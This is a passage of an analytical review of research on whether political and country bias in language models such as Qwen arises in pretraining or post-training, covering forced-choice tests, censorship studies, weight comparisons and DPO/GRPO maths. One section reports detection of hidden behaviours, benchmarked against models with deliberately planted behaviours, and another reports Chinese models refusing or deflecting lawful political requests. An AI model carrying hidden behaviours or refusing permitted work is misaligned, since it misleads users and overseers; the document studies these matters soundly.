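Yi is the exception only because of a correction to the scoring. Its chat model often starts an answer with an opening bracket, as in "(A)", so the letters get little probability as the first token. Bladon and Bent supplied the bracket and measured the letters' probabilities after it. This changed the score from −0.22 to −0.72 and turned an apparent shift towards China into one away from it. Without it, all seven families would have fitted the pattern. Bladon and Bent deserve credit for making the correction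 anyway, but the direction of Yi's shift is not very secure, because it depends on how the bracket is handled.

The label "maker's side" also covers two things. For a Chinese developer it means favouring the home country, while for a Western one it only means disfavouring China. Mistral's chat model scores −1.46 on France when prompted in English, which is odds of more than 4 to 1 against its developer's own country. The three Western models disfavour China most when the opponent is Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when it is the United States. One would expect the opposite if Meta's and Google's post-training had taught their models to side with the United States. A general tendency to disfavour great powers would fit these results about as well.

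Finished models in other studies show similar-looking patterns. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) found more negative signals for China and Russia, and more positive ones for Britain, the United States and France, across four models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. It found that all seven Chinese models produced more state-aligned framing on Chinese prompts than either of the two non-Chinese models, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither result shows which stage of training produced the pattern.

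### Checks on the chat models

Bladon and Bent ran several checks on whether the prompt's wording produced the preferences. By default, only the chat models received a sentence acknowledging valid perspectives on both sides. Giving that sentence to both types of model, or to neither, changed the measured shifts for Qwen and Mistral only slightly. Rewording the question never reversed a preference.

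Another check replaced the real countries with invented ones, some with names that suggest a particular culture, such as Zhaodong (Chinese) and Bretherland (English). Qwen rated Zhaodong highest, at +0.88, and Bretherland lowest, at −1.03, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. The models cannot have read news about these places, so at least part of the preference depends on how a name sounds rather than on remembered facts. This is not evidence of post-training, because a model must learn from a large body of text that "Zhaodong" sounds Chinese, and it may learn its opinion of Chinese-sounding places in the same way.

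They also instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Its score moved from +3.09 to +1.37 on the question about more justified conduct, and from −3.11 to −1.99 on the opposite question. On average, about 54 per cent of the preference remained, still more than 5 to 1 in China's favour. The instruction would probably have reduced the preference further if it were only a shallow habit of phrasing.

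The free-generation check is less favourable to the study's conclusion. Each chat model wrote one or two sentences of reasoning and then chose A or B, 60 times in all. Bladon and Bent scored each choice +1 for China or −1 for the other country, and also recorded the log-odds at the point where the model wrote the letter.

| Chat model | Forced choice (log-odds) | After reasoning (log-odds) | Average letter choice |
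|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +2.91 | +0.84 | +0.03 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.17 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| GLM 4 | −0.10 | −2.47 | −0.05 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.72 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA 3 | −0.96 | −0.52 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.01 | −4.65 | −0.42 |
| Mistral | −2.77 | −3.27 | −0.50 |

The sign agrees with that of the forced-choice score for every model except Baichuan, which is near neutral on both. But Qwen's odds in favour of China drop from 18 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and it chooses China's letter almost exactly half the time. Qwen tends to pick B, so it writes that China's action seems more justified when China is B and that the other country's does when China is A. Bladon and Bent regard the Qwen result as independent of the type of test. That seems right about its direction, but a user who read Qwen's written answers to these scenarios would see little or no overall preference for China.

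GLM's result raises doubts about the count of six families out of seven. Its post-training appears to move the score towards China, from −1.47 to −0.10. But the chat model scores −2.47 after writing out its reasoning, and −0.32 when neutral filler text replaces that reasoning, so the reasoning brings out the lean against China. Bladon and Bent suggest that Zhipu's post-training changed the first token but not the underlying preference. If so, GLM is a poor example of post-training that shifts a model towards its maker.

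### Whether the test can read a base model

The conclusion holds only if the base models' neutral scores reflect real neutrality. A first check is compliance, the share of probability a model puts on the permitted letters. Mistral's base model had a compliance of 0.0004 in English, so its score is based on how it divided just 0.04 per cent of its probability. Its chat model reached only 0.09. The other six base models were all at 0.99 or above.

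High compliance shows that a model has picked up the format, but not that its choice of letter depends on the content. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from a United States census survey. The models' answers depended heavily on how the options were labelled and ordered, with a general bias towards A. When averaged over all orders of the options, every base model's responses were close to uniform, whatever its size or training data. The instruction-tuned models' responses varied much more from question to question.

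Bladon and Bent also averaged over orders and found the same pattern of near-even base models and more opinionated chat models, so their neutral base models could be an artefact of the test. The comparison is imperfect because the census questions are about things like the respondent's sex and health insurance. A language model has neither, so it is reasonable for its answers to be evenly spread, whereas a scenario about two countries gives it something to judge.

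Asking two opposite questions should show whether a base model is ignoring their content, and it did for one model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A real preference would make the scores on the two questions negatively correlated, but this base model gave nearly the same answer to both, and its scores had a correlation of +0.91. Bladon and Bent therefore excluded the family. The correlation was +0.06 for the family's chat model and −0.62 for Qwen's chat model.

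The coherence filter can keep a scenario even if base models answer it at random. A scenario needs the right reversal of sign in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and language. If all 21 chat-model combinations pass, only 9 of the 21 base-model combinations have to, and coin flips would produce 10 or 11. When Bladon and Bent raised the requirement to 90 per cent, each of the 18 remaining scenarios must have had the right reversal in at least 17 of the 21 base-model combinations, so most base models did respond to the meaning of the question on these scenarios. Qwen's scores hardly changed, at −0.13 for the base model and +3.05 for the chat model. This is better evidence than compliance that Qwen's base model is nearly neutral, although that model could be among the exceptions the filter still allows.

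*Look at the Text* (2024) notes that researchers score base models by probabilities because these models follow instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpretable. But the first token can misrepresent a chat model, which may open with "Sure" or a refusal. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in six chat models on 414 opinion questions. The most probable first letter differed from the written answer 66 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13 per cent for the largest. GLM's chat model is an extreme case. It begins every answer with a line break, so its compliance was about 3 in 100 million until Bladon and Bent supplied the line break themselves. Using either method for both kinds of model therefore puts one kind at a disadvantage.

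Bladon and Bent concede that their test cannot tell whether post-training creates a bias or reveals one the base model already had. They think the Qwen pair of base and chat models supports the first explanation, because the base model almost always answers A or B as asked (its compliance is 0.998). That would be convincing if a base model that reliably answers A or B also reliably expressed its preferences that way, but nobody has shown this.

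Fine-tuning Qwen's base model on multiple-choice questions unrelated to countries, then running the scenarios again, would test whether Alibaba's post-training installed the preference or surfaced it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) used a similar method on 56 base models. Those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for the same amount of pretraining compute. The difference disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same set of roughly 100,000 practice questions, because the newer models had mostly had more practice at the task. If Qwen's score stayed near zero after fine-tuning, that would support the view that post-training installed the preference. If it rose a long way towards +2.91, post-training had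 largely surfaced something the base model already contained.

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt would take fewer resources but be less reliable. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that even ten examples often fail to make up for an unsuitable question format. Examples can also introduce bias. When Wang and colleagues included one example with the answer C, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent with a plain instruction.

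### Base models that have already seen instructions

The comparison also assumes that a released base model has had no post-training or anything like it. GLM 4's base model makes this doubtful. It scores −1.47 on China, far from the others, and its spread across countries is 19.9 percentage points, more than twice that of any other base model. Post-training reduced this spread to 3.8 points but increased the spread in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the base model had already been trained on instruction data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are near-neutral.

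GLM's developers have included instruction data in pretraining before. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 5 per cent of an earlier model's pretraining tokens came from 74 instruction datasets. It is less clear whether they did the same for GLM 4. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists web pages, Wikipedia, books, code and research papers as sources of the model's roughly ten trillion pretraining tokens, and neither mentions instruction data nor rules it out. Even if GLM 4's pretraining did include such data, that explains only why the base model has strong preferences, not why a Chinese company's instruction data would turn a model against China.

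Qwen's base model was not trained only on web text either. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, report including instruction data in pretraining, as in earlier Qwen models. For the next generation, which Bladon and Bent tested, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using Qwen2's chat models to score and filter the pretraining data, rebalance its subjects, and write some of it, particularly in mathematics, code and general knowledge. This blurs the line between pretraining and post-training, but it does not obviously weaken the Qwen result. If Qwen2's chat models had a preference for China, not enough of it reached the new base model to show up in this test.

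The Qwen reports weaken one step of the argument. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's base model as trained primarily on Chinese-language data, and argue that its neutral score disproves the idea that a Chinese corpus produces a pro-China model. But neither report's account of the pretraining data gives the share of Chinese text. If most of the corpus was in English, a neutral base model would be much less surprising.

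They also complicate the study's title, which attributes the bias to humans. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on over a million example answers and about 150,000 pairs of good and bad ones, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model. People and automated systems both labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model, under guidelines that called for answers free of bias on nationality and politics. The preference for China could be a side effect of training for other goals, the labellers may have regarded pro-China judgements as neutral, or Alibaba may have had aims it did not publish. Bladon and Bent say their data cannot separate a deliberate aim from an incidental effect, and they cannot say whether instruction tuning or preference optimization was responsible.

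### Base models prompted in Chinese

Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* compares models with and without post-training, but never varies the pretraining corpus while holding the post-training recipe fixed. Even a perfect measurement of the base models would therefore leave the "Not the Data" half of the title unsupported. The study of state-controlled media from the same month starts from the corpus instead.

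The language of the prompt is a rough substitute. A model given a scenario in Chinese draws more on what it learned from Chinese text, in which writers describe countries differently. All seven base models scored higher on China when Bladon and Bent prompted them in Chinese.

| Base model | Change from English to Chinese prompts |
|---|---|
| GLM 4 | +0.81 |
| Mistral | +0.60 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.32 |
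| Yi 1.5 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.13 |
| LLaMA 3 | +0.06 |

Bladon and Bent use these numbers only as a baseline for the chat models and do not test them separately. All seven changes are in the same direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.016 in a simple sign test. Without Mistral and GLM, all five remaining changes are in the same direction, and the p-value is about 0.06.

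This is what one would expect if the corpus affects how a model judges countries. Post-training cannot explain the difference, because these models had not yet been through it (except perhaps GLM, and any others with instruction data in their pretraining). The difference also appears in models from all three countries, as one would expect if Chinese text carries similar associations wherever the developer is based. However, the effect is small. The average change in the five more reliable families is 0.17, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while Qwen's post-training multiplied them by 21.

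The sign test assumes that the seven results are independent, but they aren't, because all the models read the same translations. Claude produced these in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. A base model continues text in the style it is given, so it may lean towards China because the passage resembles a Xinhua report, and a different Chinese style might not have this effect. The model would still have learned this lean from its corpus, but it would be responding to the style of state media rather than to the Chinese language.

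A more mundane explanation is that the models' preferences are weaker in Chinese. All seven base models lean at least slightly against China in English, so anything that weakened their preferences would raise their scores. In Chinese, six of the seven scores move closer to zero without crossing it, and only Baichuan's becomes positive, at +0.07. The chat models also fit this explanation. Mistral's preference against China almost vanishes in Chinese, and Qwen's preference for China drops from +2.91 to +1.92. French prompts partly test the explanation, because if preferences were generally weaker outside English, they should be weaker in French too. But the Gemma, Yi and GLM chat models were more negative about China in French than in English. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the language, which favours the corpus explanation, though not decisively.

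Five of the seven chat models moved towards China under Chinese prompts. On average they moved 0.20 further than their base models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). According to the study's abstract, Mistral, the French model, becomes pro-France only when prompted in French. Its score on France rose by 1.91, to +0.45, but its compliance also rose, from 0.09 to 0.60, so the two scores are hard to compare. Five of the other six chat models also scored above zero on France under French prompts, and Gemma scored higher than Mistral.

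### An earlier comparison that went the other way

The idea that post-training adds geopolitical bias would have seemed odd in 2023. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim them. They compared BLOOM, an early open base model trained on 46 languages, with BLOOMZ, its instruction-tuned version. They ranked the claimants by the probability each model gave to their names, rather than to multiple-choice letters.

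The bias score compares how often a model names the country that controls a territory when asked in that country's language (C) and when asked in a rival claimant's language (N). The score is 100 × (C − N)/N, so it is zero for a model whose answers do not depend on the language. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM named the controlling country 71.6 per cent of the time in that country's language and 36.9 per cent in rivals' languages, for a score of 94.2. For BLOOMZ, its instruction-tuned version, the figures were 67.1 and 48.9 per cent, for a score of 37.1. By this measure, instruction tuning reduced the bias by more than half.

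Some of that improvement may just reflect a loss of knowledge. When asked in English, BLOOM agreed with the reference list of controlling countries 58.4 per cent of the time and BLOOMZ only 50.3 per cent. Li and colleagues' score also measures something different from Bladon and Bent's. A model that sided with China in every language would get a bias score of zero on the first and a very high China score on the second. Instruction tuning could easily make a model's answers both more consistent across languages and more favourable to one country.

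BLOOM and BLOOMZ are old and weak models, so the result is only weak evidence about current post-training. It is still a counterexample to the idea that base models have no geopolitical leanings, because BLOOM had no instruction tuning and its answers about who owns a territory depended strongly on the language of the question. Li and colleagues found this by scoring the names of countries. It is unclear whether that method would find more in Qwen's base model than scoring the letters A and B did.

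## Comparing weights and activations on politically sensitive topics

Researchers can avoid the problem of test format by comparing the weights of a base model and its chat model, or their activations, which are the numbers a model computes from its weights as it processes a particular text. Neither comparison requires the models to choose a lettered option or write an answer.

Most of this work is on detecting hidden behaviours in general, with political censorship in Chinese models as one test case. This censorship is well documented, but only in finished models.

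### Refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many were about events the government had censored on social media or Wikipedia pages it had blocked. When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

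Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the rules took effect, though its academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate. Even if regulation is the cause, we can't infer which stage of training is responsible, because the rules cover training data as well as outputs.

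Pan and Xu also tested whether the training corpus could explain the whole gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Neither result separates pretraining from post-training well. A leaning learned from Chinese text could carry over into English, and developers may do more of their political post-training in Chinese. Censorship of the Chinese web is also selective, so any text missing from the corpus would concern the same sensitive topics. Pan and Xu accept that training data may be part of the explanation.

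*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the place in otherwise identical requests. Four Chinese models refused to help with lawful political activity 86 per cent of the time when it concerned China, 24 per cent when it concerned a foreign democracy and 29 per cent when the place was fictional. American models refused 23 per cent of the time for China and never for the foreign democracy. These results show that the models treat China as a special case, but they don't show at what stage of training the models learned to do so. Comparing models from different countries doesn't help identify the stage because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model's origin bundles together regulation, training data, architecture and alignment choices.

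Some restrictions may come from outside the model. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) assume that error messages and stock replies come from separate filters, and that more varied refusals come from fine-tuning. They also cite earlier research that found Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. This difference is hard to explain by Chinese post-training, and suggests that censored text can affect a model through its training corpus.

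Refusals are also an incomplete measure of censorship. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for example by redirecting the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that refusals in one model family fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while its answers slanted more towards the Communist Party's account.

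### Political concepts inside finished models

Finding a political concept inside a model is weak evidence that the model has a disposition. Researchers often look for such concepts with a probe, a simple classifier that sorts prompts into groups using the model's activations. Frank trained probes to separate 24 sensitive prompts about China from 24 matched controls, and they sorted every prompt correctly in all nine models tested. But probes trained to separate food prompts from technology prompts were just as accurate, and so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and about 4,000 activations for each, a classifier can separate the prompts however they are labeled.

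Testing a probe on topics it has not seen is more informative. On such topics, probes scored 99 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 94 per cent for a DeepSeek model. A model can evidently represent Chinese political sensitivity even if its developer does not have to censor sensitive topics.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for concepts that one model has and another lacks. They trained a network to reconstruct the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from a list of features, some common to both models and some reserved for one. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Strengthening the American feature made Llama assert American superiority. But the two models differ in both pretraining data and post-training, so the features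 could come from either stage.

### Training one model to imitate another

Comparing a base model with its own chat version removes differences in pretraining corpus. However, post-training changes a model's activations on almost every prompt, so changes specific to politics are hard to pick out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tries to filter out the general changes first.

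Their method needs a suspect, which may have a hidden behaviour, and an anchor, which they assume is clean. In the Qwen2.5 test, the suspect appears to be the chat model and the anchor the base model. They run the suspect on thousands of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and record its activations at every layer. They then train the anchor to produce the same activations on the same requests, leaving the suspect unchanged. Finally, they give both models new prompts and measure the remaining distance between them:

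s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖,

where hₗ is the list of activations at layer l on the last token of prompt x, before the model writes anything. Another version of the score uses the angle between the two lists.

The new prompts come in 518 groups of ten, each group covering one subject. If the suspect treats a subject much like any other, what the anchor learned from ordinary requests should carry over, and the score should be low. A high score means the suspect does something on that subject that the anchor could not learn from ordinary requests. This could be preparation for a refusal, a slanted account or just unusual caution, and the score cannot distinguish between them.

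For Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first out of 518, at 4.4 standard deviations above the benign average by distance and 3.6 by angle. Prompts on related subjects that should not trigger censorship scored slightly below average, which suggests that the signal is not just a reaction to China as a subject.

The signal is still modest next to those from eight models with deliberately planted behaviours.

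| Standard deviations above average, on separate test prompts | By distance | By angle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Chinese political topics | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese political topics | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Eight models with planted behaviours | 4.8 to 67 | 7.0 to 205 |

One possible reason is that the WildChat requests include some Chinese political writing, so during matching the anchor may have learned part of how Qwen treats political topics.

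As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 2's base and chat models. The Chinese political group was below the average for that pair, so chat models do not always diverge from their base models on this subject.

The DeepSeek result is close to noise. DeepSeek's ranking scored 0.21 by distance and 0.22 by angle on a measure of how well it places relevant groups near the top. Random orderings average 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the ranking is about one standard deviation better than chance. No relevant group reached its top ten.

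### Whether the signal belongs to the base model

Haselhorst and colleagues describe these tests inconsistently. In one part of their appendix, they list both Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek as base models without instruction tuning and present this as a sign of how general the method is. But in the same part they describe training the base model to imitate the instruct model, and in a later part they name the suspect as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Elsewhere they write that the anchors in the censorship tests are not ancestors of the suspects, although Qwen's base model is the direct ancestor of its chat model.

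The difference matters because a signal in a base model could mean that pretraining had already introduced the censorship. For Qwen, the evidence favours post-training. The Llama 2 control compares a base model with a chat model, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the divergence is specific to Qwen's post-training. If both of the models compared were Qwen2.5 models, one base and one chat, then only post-training separates them, so it matters less which one had to imitate the other.

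The DeepSeek test has no such safeguard. Haselhorst and colleagues identify the suspect as a base checkpoint but do not name the anchor, so even a stronger signal would be hard to attribute to pretraining or post-training.

Pretraining could still help explain why Qwen's divergence is concentrated on Chinese politics. Qwen's base model may represent the subject in much more detail than Llama 2's does, and the general changes a model learns from ordinary requests may transfer less well to that subject. A better control would be to train Qwen's base model on ordinary instructions with no political content, then repeat the test. If Chinese politics still stood out, political post-training would not be needed to explain the result.

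The appendix also contains conflicting claims about intent. Haselhorst and colleagues have "high confidence" that Qwen's developers trained the behaviour in deliberately, but they accept in their limitations that comparing a base model with a chat model cannot establish this. They are right about this limitation, because a side effect of other training would leave the same kind of difference between the two models.

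### Directions added to the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare the weights directly, so they don't need to train an imitator. A weight matrix W turns a list of activations a into an output Wa. Fine-tuning therefore changes the output by ΔW·a, where ΔW is the chat model's matrix minus the base model's. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple parts:

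ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each part responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and pushes the output along one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, for a total of 1,000 to 1,200 per model.

To find out what the directions represent, they ran a million conversations through each model and selected those whose activations pointed most strongly along or against each direction. GPT-5.1 summarized ten conversations from each end in at most ten words. They then searched these summaries for keywords.

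Six directions in Qwen 2.5 7B had labels containing words that begin with "politi", while none did in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 7B, an early model from the Allen Institute. Zhong and Raghunathan take this as a sign that Qwen's fine-tuning included Chinese political discourse. They add that Qwen 2.5 reflects the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, citing *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), which compared how 19 models portray 3,991 public figures. That study also tested finished models, so it supports the claim about Qwen's stance but doesn't show where in training the stance came from.

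The labels are weaker evidence than their count suggests. Zhong and Raghunathan print four political labels, and only one, which begins "Mostly Chinese political essays", is clearly about Chinese political content. Another describes conversations about programming, algorithms and a single political incident. They also searched the most extreme conversations directly for the Chinese word for socialism, and found 15 matches for Qwen, 11 for OLMo and 10 for Llama. They warn that this search is noisier because it covers only one conversation at each end of a direction, but it gives little reason to think Qwen is unique.

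Short labels can also omit political content. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese political doctrine, but the ten-word label mentions only sentences that break off in the middle. A count of zero therefore does not show that fine-tuning left a model's handling of politics unchanged.

OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with samples of what the model had learned from.

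| Topic | Share of instruction-tuning data | Share of preference data | Directions found in OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |

Political text was many times more common than Midjourney prompts but produced no detected direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of data may not be enough to change behaviour. This is plausible because the base model may already have handled political text much as the examples required, leaving little for fine-tuning to change. Labelling may also have missed a direction. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to the amount of data, and Qwen's six directions do not show that Alibaba used more political examples than the Allen Institute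 did.

### Leanings that both models share

Activation matching and weight comparison both measure differences, so neither can detect a leaning that pretraining installed and post-training left unchanged. If Qwen's base model had learned to favour China's position from state media and its chat model had kept that leaning, ΔW would not reflect it, and the anchor would already have it. These methods can therefore provide evidence that post-training matters, but that evidence does not count against pretraining.

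It remains unclear whether post-training created Qwen's political behaviour or brought out behaviour that was already there. The same is true of Qwen's shift towards China in the forced-choice test. The internal results make it more likely that post-training changed how Qwen handles politics, but they concern sensitive topics that Bladon and Bent left out of their scenarios, so this change and the shift towards China may have different causes.

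An internal difference also doesn't show which data caused it. The difference in Qwen could come from refusals in the instruction-tuning examples, from raters who preferred cautious answers, or from examples about unrelated topics. Comparing successive checkpoints would at least show which round of post-training introduced it.

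## Separating instruction tuning from preference optimization

Comparing a base model with its chat version measures the combined effect of every step of post-training. If D is a model's score on some test, such as its log-odds in China's favour, the total shift is a sum:

D(chat) − D(base) = [D(SFT) − D(base)] + [D(chat) − D(SFT)],

where D(SFT) is the score after instruction tuning alone. Qwen 2.5's shift of +3.06 could be about +3 from instruction tuning and almost nothing from preference optimization. It could also be +5 followed by −2, in which case Alibaba's preference data would have been reducing a leaning that its example answers had put there. Bladon and Bent measured only the left-hand side, so they cannot tell these cases apart.

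Testing a checkpoint saved between instruction tuning and preference optimization lets researchers measure the effect of each step. It doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because developers use different data for each step. To separate those, researchers have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time. As of December 2026, a search found no published test of country preference on checkpoints from successive training stages, so the best evidence comes from studies of values and of domestic political opinion.

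### What each method does with a minority view

Suppose 60 per cent of the training examples on a question favour answer A and 40 per cent favour answer B. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.

Instruction tuning minimizes the average of −log π(y | x) over the examples. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, here 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. The model therefore still gives the minority view some of the time, unless it always gives its most probable answer.

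For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss depends on how far the model has moved from its own starting point. If a share p of the pairs prefer A and the rest prefer B, the loss is lowest when

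final odds of A = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that started with even odds would end at about 58 to 1 and rarely give answer B. If the pairs are evenly split, the multiplier is 1 and DPO leaves the odds unchanged, however lopsided they were. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but the formula gives a good idea of which way DPO shifts the odds.

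Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits the size of each update. Suppose the reward goes to A 60 per cent of the time and to B otherwise, and the model gives A with probability q. The expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q = 1, so in principle GRPO eliminates the minority view. In practice it can stall before then, because if all the answers to a prompt are the same, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. GRPO also cannot teach a model an answer that it never gives.

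### Values after each step

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through both steps. They began with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They instruction-tuned each on either WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks. They then applied preference optimization with two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three methods: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO, the classic method for RLHF, maximizes a reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that drops the frozen copy and trains the model only to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

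They tested the models on 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They defined drift on a topic as the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. They also recorded how far into training that probability came close to its maximum or minimum.

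Instruction tuning changed the models quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral responses by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Training on Alpaca changed the same model's neutral share by only 1 point but raised its supportive share by 15. These differences match the data, as 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions on immigration. WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and in a sample of 500 neutral ones, 62 per cent were refusals rather than balanced answers.

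Bhatia and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning generally sets a model's values and that preference optimization rarely changes them. The second claim seems a little too strong given their own figures. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points and for immigration by 18, more than Alpaca's 15. Still, most shifts were smaller, plausibly because the preferred and rejected answers in both preference datasets usually take much the same stance and differ in style or length, which gives a model little from which to learn a value.

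To test this, they had a larger Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the data always labeled the supportive answer as preferred, and the other always labeled it as rejected. The table gives the change in the preferred stance, in percentage points, for the smaller Llama model after WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
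|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Preference optimization can evidently change a model's values a great deal when the two responses in each pair take different stances on the subject. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies a stance the model already holds and moves it only partway towards one it lacks. The immigration results fit that description, but the climate results do not. Training on data that opposed climate action cut support for it by 40 points, so the model must have supported it at least 40 per cent of the time beforehand. Yet opposition rose by 57 points and became the most common stance.

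They attribute PPO's small effects to its penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO did shift a model that had been tuned on Alpaca. With the opposing data, the model's support for immigration fell by 35 points and its opposition rose by 37, compared with a rise of 26 under DPO. It is unclear which model this was, because the published tables give identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models on all 11 topics. At least one set of figures is presumably a copying error.

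### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the balance of opinion in the training data. They used survey questions on which the majority answer differs between Democrats and Republicans, between Americans with more and less education, or between evangelical Protestants and other Americans. For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways: instruction tuning alone, or instruction tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used evenly balanced data.

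Liu and colleagues did not score the base models, which chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions. They attribute this to the question format rather than to a preference. It is similarly unclear whether the near-neutral results for the base models in Bladon and Bent's test reflect the models' preferences.

The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group's majority, among the answers that match either group's majority. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from one half than the first group's share of the training data was. When Liu and colleagues tuned Llama on 60 per cent Democratic answers, 72 of every 100 answers that matched either party matched the Democrats. The agreement score was therefore 0.72, and the amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12.

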